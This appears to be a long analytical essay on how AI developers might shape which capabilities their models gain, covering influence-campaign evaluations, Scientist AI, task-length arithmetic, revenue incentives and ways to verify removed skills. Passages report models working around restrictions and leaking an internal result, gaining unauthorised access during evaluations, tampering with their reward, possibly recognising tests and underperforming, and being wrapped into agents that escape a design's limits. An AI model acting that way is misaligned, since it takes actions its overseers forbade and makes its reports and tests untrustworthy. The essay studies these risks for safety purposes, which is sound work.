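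Anthropic tests a different skill, running a whole influence campaign. *An update on our election safeguards* reports that, with safeguards removed, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks in the first version of this test. By July, Anthropic had made the test harder. A model now spends several simulated weeks on imitation social media platforms, where it has to obtain phone numbers and accounts, post messages, follow the response and recover when a platform bans it. The test has two campaigns, one to discourage people from voting for a candidate and one to inflame divisions between social groups.

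The helpful-only version of Opus 5 had a median score of 23.5 out of 32 on the first campaign and 26 on the second, close to Mythos 5's 24 and 23.5. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Opus 5 was still far from able to run such an operation by itself, and that a real campaign would need substantial human direction at many steps. A score above 70 per cent can be compatible with that conclusion if the missed points include steps that no real campaign can skip. The version with normal safety training refused both campaigns.

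That reassurance had weakened by September. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2 harmful manipulation threshold". The company called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated and the targets were simulated. The use of simulated targets affects low scores too. A model that is poor at obtaining fake accounts may still be excellent at changing the mind of the person it talks to, and a human organiser could supply the accounts. The campaign test would therefore be more informative alongside an experiment with real listeners.

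### Persuading people of things that are true

A model with no power to persuade would be a worse assistant. A patient who wants to stop taking antibiotics after two days may need a good argument for finishing the course, and a small charity could benefit from a cheap, effective fundraiser. In the 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories and research in which chatbots talked people into them.

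A developer can encourage the first use without giving up much. Since false claims persuaded no better than true ones, an honest model shouldn't be at a disadvantage in an argument. In the 2025 experiments, training open models to imitate successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points, with no detectable loss of persuasiveness. The developer also has to look after accuracy because listeners are so bad at noticing when claims are inaccurate.

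But true claims can still mislead. If there are ten good arguments for a policy and ten against, a model that presents only the first ten gives people a distorted picture. One remedy is to have the model mention the other side. On Anthropic's own test of political even-handedness, Opus 5 acknowledged opposing views in 75.8 per cent of cases in the Claude app, up from 59.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. That works for contested policies, but a model assisting a doctor shouldn't give equal time to the claim that antibiotics are poison.

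The developer of a widely used model would then usually decide which questions are settled. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could influence public debates by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models. A company that allowed its model to persuade people only of true things would reduce the danger from dishonest users but gain more influence over what everyone else believes.

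## Whether reasoning can advance without autonomy

An autonomous model carries out long tasks without a person directing each step. People who want to shape capability profiles would like models to reason very well before they can work autonomously, because a model that works alone for days has more chances to do damage with fewer chances for people to notice. Several researchers have designed systems that would reason without acting. The main difficulty is that a model that makes fewer mistakes per step can finish longer tasks, so better reasoning extends autonomous work even if nobody trains for it. Developers have more control over what a model can access and whether it keeps trying when blocked.

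### Limiting the subject, the task or the combination

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described "STEM AI" in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). A developer would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, inside a closed environment, and inspect its internal workings to check that it isn't reasoning about anything outside that environment. The model might design excellent materials while knowing too little about people to deceive them, but it would be useless for forecasting an election or drafting a treaty. Today's language models learn much of their reasoning from human writing, so a developer would need a very different training corpus.

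In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services", in which separate systems each do a bounded task with limited resources. One might design a chip and another check the design. Drexler argued that many such services together could do what people expect from a single superintelligent agent, including improving AI itself. But something has to choose which service to call next, and a program that does this to pursue a long-term goal is close to being an agent.

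In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. He would allow powerful tools that lack at least one of these properties, and would discourage systems with all three through limits on computation and strict legal liability. His plan would allow a general, intelligent model that only answers questions, so it depends on how hard it is for somebody else to make that model autonomous.

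### How Scientist AI would work

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed design, Scientist AI, as an alternative to building general agents. It argues that an agent needs three things to be dangerous: intelligence, affordances (the actions open to it) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, limit the affordances to stating probabilities, and have no goals. For example, a system that only estimates who will win a chess game needs no preference for either player, unlike a program that plays to win.

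The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. The world model weighs each theory by how well it fits and how briefly someone could write it down. In the standard version,

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−*L*)

where *L* is the theory's length in bits. If two theories explain a drug trial equally well but one is three bits longer, the shorter one gets eight times the weight, or 8/9 against 1/9. If the shorter theory implies that the drug harms 1 per cent of patients and the longer one implies 40 per cent, the inference machine should answer about 5.3 per cent. A hospital that accepts at most 3 per cent would then refuse the drug, whereas a system that relied only on the likelier theory would have approved it. No computer can list every theory, so a neural network has to approximate this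 average.

The system also has to learn from human writing without adopting human aims. Its training data would record a sentence X from a website as "someone wrote X", and the system would treat whether X is true as a hidden fact that may or may not explain why the person wrote it. It could then learn from a liar's letters and predict what the liar will write next without learning to lie.

### The safety case and its gaps

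In July 2026, LawZero, the non-profit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, published a mathematical argument for the design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper requires training to be "consequence-invariant", which means developers may train the system to predict the effects of its own answers, but may never reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happened after people used those answers. The system would therefore receive no reward for the published forecasts discussed earlier, which can help to make themselves come true.

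A guardrail checks each answer before release. It compares the predicted chance of a specified harm if the system answers with the chance if it stays silent, and withholds the answer if the difference is too large. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm consistently, across many questions, to get past this. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

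Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training makes some predictors more likely than others. *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The argument depends on *R* and *C* both being small. If a harmful plan needed 20 independent underestimates, each with a 10 per cent chance, *R* would be tiny. But one learned feature could cause all 20 errors at once, and then *R* or *C* could be far larger, though the bound would still hold. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both to be small, mainly that training never rewards a predictor for the harm it would do, but they have not measured either in a trained system.

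The paper also specifies what converting raw text into "someone wrote X" must achieve, but it doesn't give a finished algorithm for doing so. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that other people build around the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions and describes agentic extensions as a current direction of research. The experimental paper listed on LawZero's research page in late November found that existing open models could detect artificial disturbances to their own internal activity. That is relevant to whether a model might notice that it is in training, but it doesn't test whether a Scientist AI would work.

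### Why small gains make long tasks possible

A model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes an *n*-step task with probability *p*ⁿ, if the steps are independent and any mistake ruins the task. It therefore succeeds half the time at tasks of ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps.

| Accuracy per step | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 22 steps |
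| 0.999 | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds less than one point to its score on short questions but lets it complete tasks about ten times as long. A developer can't easily avoid this increase in task length, because safety-relevant skills, such as writing a proof with 500 steps, need the same reliability.

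*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derived the formula and then tested where it breaks down. The models were given a list of common words, each with a number. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in the first group, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. Larger models lasted longer, even though their extra knowledge was of no use in the task.

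Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers varied the number of errors in the record of the model's earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more the model made, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models still showed the effect, but letting models reason before each answer removed it, at least in the Qwen3 models tested. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to aim for success instead of continuing the pattern, or that old mistakes affected the models less because their earlier reasoning was no longer in their context.

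Training a model to reason removed one of the obstacles to long work, which makes it harder to separate reasoning from autonomy. Reasoning models could also do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 handled 2,176 additions with at least 80 per cent accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. The formula gives an accuracy per step of about 99.99 per cent for GPT-5 and 99.81 per cent for Gemini, so a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point corresponds to an eighteenfold difference in the number of additions. Adding numbers is much simpler than running a business, however, and Sinha and colleagues regard success at their task as necessary but not sufficient for long work in the real world.

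Mistakes in real work can often be fixed, which the formula doesn't account for. If a programming model errs on 1 per cent of steps but finds and fixes nine in ten of those errors by running tests, its effective accuracy is 99.9 per cent per step. The formula also leaves out differences in difficulty between tasks. If a model is 99.9 per cent accurate per step on half of its tasks and 98 per cent accurate on the others, its overall success rate falls to one half when tasks are about 111 steps long, whereas applying the formula to its average accuracy gives 66.

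### Time horizons and agentic practice

METR measures a model's autonomy by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes |
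| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and predate a March correction that lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the figure for Opus 4.6. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the last row is only a lower bound, and the table can't show whether growth has since sped up or slowed.

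Developers increasingly train models on agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps. They could leave this training out, but METR's figures don't show how much it contributes, because models also improved at reasoning over the same period. In the January data, time horizons doubled every 89 days from 2024 onwards, compared with about 196 days over the whole series since 2019. If agentic training explained the entire difference, horizons would take just over two years to grow from one hour to sixteen without it, instead of about one year. That delay would be valuable, but reasoning models also arrived after 2024 and probably account for part of the speedup.

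The strength of Anthropic's models on long computer tasks suggests that practice matters, but Opus 5 improved greatly at cyberattacks without deliberate practice. Training one copy of a model on reasoning alone and another on agentic tasks too could settle whether reasoning can advance without autonomy. Both copies would need a well-designed scaffold to direct their work. No such comparison exists for Opus 5.

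### Turning answers into actions

A very simple scaffold can turn a question-answering model into an agent. It prompts the model for the best next action, given a goal and a record of what has happened so far, then carries out that action, adds the result to the record and repeats. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that somebody could turn Scientist AI into an agent this way, deliberately or by accident.

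Restricting Scientist AI to outputting probabilities doesn't prevent a scaffold from using it to act autonomously. At each step, the scaffold can get 20 possible actions from an ordinary language model, ask Scientist AI how likely each is to achieve the goal, and choose the one with the highest probability. A task of 100 steps would take 2,000 questions. This works even if Scientist AI keeps no memory of earlier questions, because the scaffold keeps the record.

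LawZero says that its design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals, but a more accurate predictor also makes a more capable agent once someone puts it in a loop. If LawZero or another careful operator runs the system, the guardrail could block harmful steps, and the operator could look for accounts that send thousands of related questions with a growing record attached. Neither measure would work on a copy of the weights run by someone else.

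### Whether tools can compete with agents

Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outcompete AI systems that only give advice. Agents are faster because they don't wait for a person to approve each action. They can also become more intelligent, because they choose which calculations to run, which data to learn from and which experiments to try. If he is right, a model developed without autonomy will eventually reason less well than one developed with it.

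Human supervision causes less delay if people check less often. If a model takes 10 seconds per step and a person needs two minutes to approve one, a task of 200 steps takes about 33 minutes without approval and over seven hours with approval at every step. Checking every twentieth step brings it down to 53 minutes. Supervision can therefore be more practical than one might expect from Gwern's argument, although the commercial incentive to build agents remains.

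Bengio and colleagues accept that choosing matters to intelligence but deny that the model needs goals of its own to do it. They move the choices out of the model. A predictor can estimate how much each of several experiments would reduce uncertainty, and ordinary code, which people can inspect, can pick the most informative one. A model searching for a proof also has to decide which approach to pursue, but it needs access only to a proof checker. Developers can therefore let a model reason at length without letting it send messages or change files elsewhere.

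It is less clear whether these designs can keep up with frontier AI. Bengio and colleagues say in the 2025 paper that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it guards. Critics worry that frontier AI is advancing so fast, and costs so much to match, that Scientist AI will arrive too late. Drexler's services are easier to start building because companies can use existing models. Aguirre proposes changing the competition through law, so that a company pays for the risk when it combines all three properties.

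### Two pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, which supports Gwern's view that autonomy helps with hard intellectual work. But OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the same persistence led the model to work around restrictions. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when blocked. In one case, this model published a result it had been told to share only inside the company.

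That difference concerns propensity as well as capability. A developer could train a model to reason for hours and still stop the first time it is blocked. OpenAI chose to keep the persistence and add supervision. It built tests from the incidents and a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, because steps that look harmless separately can add up to something nobody would approve. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, which made it safer but presumably also more useful for autonomous work.

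OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. The company judged the actions they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention after several weeks. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI, which had designed the safeguards around the same incidents.

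After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations, Anthropic paused training in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that most of this training had resumed by 31 August, while some environments still awaited review. In April, Anthropic had already frozen changes to its environments for about a month because it was creating them faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10 per cent of them for faults such as rewarding cheating or setting tasks that didn't work.

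To test how such faults affect a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The version from before this training misbehaved less. The experiment used only flawed environments, so it exaggerates a production model's exposure to them, but it suggests that developers can make agentic training less dangerous by fixing the tasks. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also considers its environments a source of the problem.

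Neither company used its pause to try to build a model that reasons well but acts little. OpenAI's monitor lets the user resume a session after a false alarm, and Anthropic puts a faulty environment back into training once someone has fixed it.

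## What customers pay for and how it steers training

A developer that held back its models' autonomy would limit one of the skills that earn the most money. AI companies charge most business customers by the amount of text a model processes, and an agent that works alone for an hour processes far more than a chatbot answering a question. This encourages companies to train models for programming and long tasks, while most protective skills have fewer buyers. Companies have sometimes given up revenue for safety, but usually by restricting who could use a model or delaying its release, and rarely by changing what it learned.

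### Where the revenue comes from

Anthropic published detailed accounts before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, attributes 79 per cent of the nine-month total to consumption, for which customers paid per token, and 21 per cent to subscriptions. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) puts consumption at 83 per cent for the first half of the year, so its share must have fallen to about 75 per cent in the third quarter.

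These shares describe how customers pay, and programming contributes to both. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by February, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. At the first quarter's pace, Anthropic's total revenue was about $19 billion a year, so Claude Code brought in very roughly an eighth. That fraction understates the importance of programming because it excludes the programming tools that other companies build on Anthropic's models. The Irish Times attributes the surge in revenue early in the year to Claude Code, and reports that Anthropic and its rivals are still trying to enter a much larger market beyond coding.

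Office workers who don't program spend little so far, averaging less than $75 a month each on Anthropic's business plan, according to the company's prospectus (reported in Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). But businesses adopted Claude Cowork, an agent for office work released in January 2026, faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage, so the mix of spending may change.

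Charging by the token brings in more revenue from long tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens it reads and $20 per million it writes, so Anthropic charges about 1.8 cents for a question of 2,000 tokens with an answer of 500. It charges $44 for an agent that repairs a program in 200 steps, reading 50,000 tokens and writing 1,000 at each step. Discounts for text the model has already read would reduce this, but even a tenth of it is more than 200 times the charge for the question. A forecast that saves a hospital millions may take only a few dollars' worth of tokens, so a developer that wanted to profit from forecasting would have to charge for it another way.

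### From sales to training tasks

Anthropic's early focus on training its models for coding helped it win business customers, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Their payments gave it a reason to train further on coding. Programming is also easy to train for, because existing software often comes with tests that reinforcement learning can use to check the model's work. A developer can take a bug that somebody has already fixed, restore the faulty version, and reward the model when its repair passes the tests.

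Other occupations cost more to turn into training environments. Sacra expects Anthropic to expand into finance, law, marketing and healthcare administration. A model might collect a company's figures, update a spreadsheet and prepare a presentation for investors, but no simple program can check whether the presentation is good, so the developer has to pay experts to write tasks and marking schemes. If a task made from an old bug costs $5 and one that takes a lawyer three hours costs $600, a budget of $6 million buys 1.2 million bug tasks or 10,000 legal tasks. Law firms may pay enough for the result to justify the expense. Training a model to help hospitals write software specifications would require equally expensive experts, but hospitals have less money to pay for the result.

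Models can reduce these costs by doing some of the work. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic uses Claude to generate and process training data and to automate evaluations and safety audits. That could make practice material for protective skills cheaper too, but somebody still has to check it, as Anthropic's trouble with faulty environments shows.

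Spending on different skills is hard to compare. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but this includes serving customers and other work, so we can't tell how much went into teaching models to program. The sums mentioned earlier for protective skills are tiny by comparison. Four forecasting startups, for example, had raised about $15 million between them. But forecasters also benefit from the general training that frontier companies pay for, so comparing the two sums makes forecasting look more neglected than it is.

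Benchmarks give developers more reason to train for programming because buyers and investors use them to compare models. PitchBook (2026), which provides data to investors, cites Claude Opus 4.8's score of 69.2 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, against 58.6 for GPT-5.5, when it assesses how well Anthropic can defend its position against competitors, though it considers Claude Code itself the stronger protection. Either way, a lead in programming counts towards the company's value, and it would be easier to turn into sales than a lead in calibration or proof.

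Customers also switch quickly. Many companies use both Anthropic and OpenAI, and move work to whichever has the better model for it. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A developer that spent half a year on software verification and fell behind in programming could lose many customers before that work produced results. Open models add to the pressure. They processed more than half of all text on Vercel, a platform for software developers, in August, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money. Customers evidently pay a premium for some of its models' abilities, so Anthropic can't let those abilities fall behind.

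Anthropic also uses Claude's programming and research skills itself. Since April 2026, its internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, has exceeded its staff costs, excluding share awards. That use grew more than 250-fold between January and September, and includes running experiments as well as writing code. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that using AI models to build their successors is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company claims it would otherwise lose to its rivals. Building successors is the skill William MacAskill most wants developers to hold back, and Anthropic would still have a strong incentive to develop it even if outside customers changed what they bought.

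### When a weakness helps to sell a model

A model that lacks a dangerous skill can also have a commercial advantage. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it expected the model's safety classifiers to intervene about 85 per cent less often than those on Fable 5. Anthropic's own applications send blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8, so the customer gets a weaker model for that part of the job.

Wrongly blocked requests are a bigger problem for agents because one task involves many requests. If a classifier wrongly blocks 1 per cent of an agent's requests, and the blocks are independent, it will interrupt about 40 per cent of tasks that take 50 requests. Reducing the wrongful blocks by 85 per cent lowers that to about 7 per cent. These rates are invented, but the same effect could lead a company that runs agents all day to choose a slightly less capable model that is interrupted less often.

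The 85 per cent figure doesn't measure the effect of leaving cyber tasks out of training. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic also made the classifiers less restrictive and let everyone use Opus 5 to search source code for flaws. A classifier that judges users' requests would block the same ones however poorly the model answered them, so the model's weakness reduces interruptions mainly by giving the company a reason to relax the rules. Opus 5 was weak at exploiting flaws rather than finding them. Customers also had a financial reason to choose Opus 5, since it cost half as much per token as Fable 5.

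The benefit is therefore plausible, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much revenue it brought in. Mowshowitz writes that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and Anthropic's growth slowed in the quarter when Opus 5 came out. He doesn't blame the missing cyber training, but fewer interruptions were not enough to make the model a great success.

The incentive should be strongest for skills that few customers need and many safeguards block, such as virology troubleshooting. A bank loses nothing if its model can't advise on growing viruses, but it loses time if a classifier mistakes a question about computer viruses for one about biological viruses. The incentive doesn't apply to persuasion, because sellers want it and few safeguards block it.

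### Paying for protective skills

Governments and philanthropists could make protective skills more profitable by promising to pay for them, as MacAskill suggests. Suppose a developer can use a team either to improve programming, which would bring in $50 million, or to improve software verification, which would bring in $10 million. A government promises another $60 million for a model that can verify 80 per cent of a hidden set of programs. If the developer thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding, verification has an expected value of $52 million, and the developer should assign the team to it. The government pays nothing if the model fails, but it needs a test that is hard to game, with specifications written by people who use the software.

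A frontier company may still give little attention to a promise of $60 million. Anthropic earned that much every eight hours in the third quarter, and managers may not want to divert good researchers for it. The money would go further with smaller developers, such as the forecasting startup Mantic. A philanthropist could pay such companies to work on verification or decision support without waiting for a large company to become interested. This would help a useful skill arrive sooner, but it wouldn't delay dangerous ones.

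A funder could also pay for training environments and benchmarks that every developer can use. If a good set of verification tasks costs $20 million and is worth $6 million to each of five developers, none will build it alone, although it would be worth $30 million to them together. Benchmarks for alignment failures may be an even better purchase, because the agents in Anthropic's study needed several good benchmarks for each failure. The funder should keep some tasks secret so that developers can't train on all of them, and shouldn't publish environments that teach attacks.

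Legal liability makes dangerous skills less profitable, and Anthony Aguirre's plan relies partly on this. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a dangerous skill earns $200 million a year and has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, so society would be better off without the skill. Anthropic's shareholders can lose at most the company's market value, which Scripps News put at around $1.3 trillion after its first days of trading. Their expected loss is about $130 million a year, less than the skill earns, so they would do better to keep it. Anthropic warns investors that liabilities from a catastrophe could exceed its insurance. Liability is better suited to smaller, more frequent harms, such as an agent damaging a customer's systems.

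Licensing doesn't depend on a company's ability to pay afterwards. A regulator could approve a model after one week if testers found it weak at writing exploits, and after three months if they found it strong. When most revenue comes from models less than six months old, the extra time on the market would be worth far more than most prizes. Even companies that care little about safety would then have a reason to want a skewed profile. But they would also profit from making a model look weaker than it is, so testers would have to try hard to bring out its full ability.

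### When companies gave up revenue

Market demand can't explain everything developers do. Anthropic has made several decisions that probably cost it money.

| Decision | What it gave up | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Offering Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | Sales to everyone else | Access |
| Opposing mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | Some government business | Permitted uses |
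| Delaying new models | Earlier sales | Timing of all skills |
| Leaving cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training | Possibly some security customers | What the model was good at |

The dispute over surveillance and weapons was costly because the US government responded by restricting its business with Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. A court ruled largely in Anthropic's favour in August, but in September an appeals court upheld the company's separate designation as a supply-chain risk. More recently, within two weeks of the listing, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed its next training run. Scripps News reports that he called the delays costly and that Anthropic would use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security projects.

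Anthropic's legal form allows such choices. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) tells investors that the company must balance their financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and its purpose of developing AI responsibly. This requirement lets Anthropic sacrifice revenue but doesn't specify how much. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how far Anthropic would go. A company selling shares has an obvious reason to do that, and the delays Anthropic announced a month later suggest it was willing to go further than he inferred.

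Some apparent sacrifices also serve the business. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its terms brought in 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over nine months. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* notes that these customers probably include AI companies training their own models on Claude's answers. Cutting them off would cost revenue now, but it would slow competitors and make Claude's skills, including dangerous ones, harder to copy.

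Only the last decision in the table changed the order in which skills arrived, and it concerned a skill that most customers don't need. None of the decisions required Anthropic to let its models fall behind in programming or long-running work. Demand therefore seems to determine which skills developers advance first, though they have some freedom over skills that bring in little money. They may be able to hold back virology troubleshooting, but probably not autonomy unless a law or a very large buyer changes which skills are profitable.

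## Checking what developers have actually done

A regulator who rewarded companies for limiting their models' dangerous skills would need to distinguish a model that lacks a skill from one that only seems to lack it. A tester can do this in five steps: find out what the developer changed, test a version that doesn't refuse, try hard to bring out the skill, compare the model with one of equal general ability, and have an outsider repeat the work. No developer's published evidence covers all five steps well. The clearest measurements come from small research models and biological models, and the released chatbots are much harder to judge.

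### What the developer changed

A company can change the training data, the tasks in post-training, or only what users may get from the finished model. People easily confuse these. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Claims Journal ran a Bloomberg story that correctly explains that guardrails stop the model from answering certain requests. But the headline, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), could be read to mean that the model itself lacks those capabilities.

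Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different classifiers, according to their shared system card (Anthropic, 2026). When one of Fable 5's classifiers flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Anthropic's own apps send it to the older Opus 4.8. Programmers who use the API get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. A cybersecurity test of Fable 5 in the apps therefore mostly measures Opus 4.8, and Anthropic finds that the two perform similarly. The scores would make Fable 5 look like a strong model that is weaker at cybersecurity, but the dip would come from rerouting requests to Opus 4.8.

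The difference between blocking a skill and never teaching it matters once somebody gets past the safeguards. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic considers its cyber safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. But Anthropic thinks a determined attempt by a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. A thief would gain much less from a model that had never learned the subject.

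Fable 5's classifiers also block some work on building frontier language models, such as designing the systems that run pretraining, because Anthropic wants to avoid speeding up other developers who may lack adequate safeguards. This restricts customers' access to the skill, but Anthropic used the model extensively internally before releasing it.

A vague statement can mislead readers in ways that are harder to notice than a wrong headline. In its system card for Sonnet 5, dated 30 June 2026, Anthropic mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". It doesn't say in the card what its classifiers looked for, so a reader who knows of the company's research on removing weapons-related text might assume that Anthropic removed such text from Sonnet 5's training data.

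### Refusals that look like ignorance

Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. The model first scored zero on a set of free-response questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. The researchers then made a helpful-only version by using reinforcement learning to reward compliance. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and general capability held up. After further training in biology, the model outscored human experts on the same questions. A company could therefore mislead readers about what its model can do by publishing only the first score, even though that score is accurate.

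Sonnet 5 also scored zero on three cybersecurity tests with its default safeguards on. With the safeguards off, it found flaws in 54.5 per cent of the targets in OSS-Fuzz and reproduced 52.7 per cent of the known flaws in CyberGym.

Switching off classifiers may leave a model's own refusals in place. Anthropic says it turned off all safeguards for the cyber tests, but its cyber chapter doesn't mention using the helpful-only version, though Anthropic used that version for biology. Sonnet 5 refuses malicious programming requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but it also refuses more harmless ones. If it declined some test tasks, its scores understate its skill.

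### How hard anyone tried

A developer can also get a low score by giving up early. Wallace and colleagues set a demanding standard by imagining an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars of computing power. They trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it extra practice in biology. The trained model scored one point higher than a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 on one of the company's four biology tests and lower on the others. OpenAI concluded that even after this training, the model stayed below the "High" level in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which is a conclusion about its absolute level rather than its profile.

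Uneven effort can distort a comparison. OpenAI gave gpt-oss this extra training but tested rival open models without it, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. A developer trying to exaggerate its restraint would make its new model look less capable by training the older model carefully and barely prompting the new one.

Some knowledge doesn't appear in a model's answers. Evo 2, described in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), was trained on 9 trillion DNA base pairs to predict genetic sequences. Its developers left out of the training data viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people). This weakened its predictions for human viruses, as *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes. But Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation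 Models* that a simple statistical tool could still extract useful predictions about such viruses from Evo 2's internal activity. Fine-tuning also restored part of the missing skill, and the improvement carried over easily between closely related species but poorly across wider groups.

A language model might also recognise a test and deliberately underperform. Sonnet 5's internal activity appears to distinguish tests from real use in most cases. Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour. Its monitoring found no deliberate underperformance, but the company had used the model too little internally for that to be strong evidence.

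### Finding a fair comparison

The best comparison is between two models that differ only in the intervention. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained such pairs at Anthropic. They trained one model in each pair on ordinary data and the other on the same number of documents after a classifier had removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

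Filtering lowered accuracy on the WMDP hazard questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing gets 25 per cent, so the model's advantage over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8, which matches the 33 per cent reduction that Anthropic reports. This doesn't mean that the model lost a third of its ability to help somebody build a weapon. Tests of general knowledge, science, prose and code showed no significant loss, and results in mathematics were noisy. The researchers tried several filtering thresholds and reported one with a good trade-off, which probably makes the filter look slightly better than it is.

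Experiments by Chen, Tucker and colleagues also show why a developer needs to report more than its classifier's accuracy. The classifier that best sorted artificial test documents needed too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers tried using it to recheck documents flagged by one that needed less. The model trained on the filtered data knew slightly more about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data, possibly because the artificial documents were too unlike real ones. The researchers left resistance to fine-tuning for later work, and they don't say that any released Claude model used the filter.

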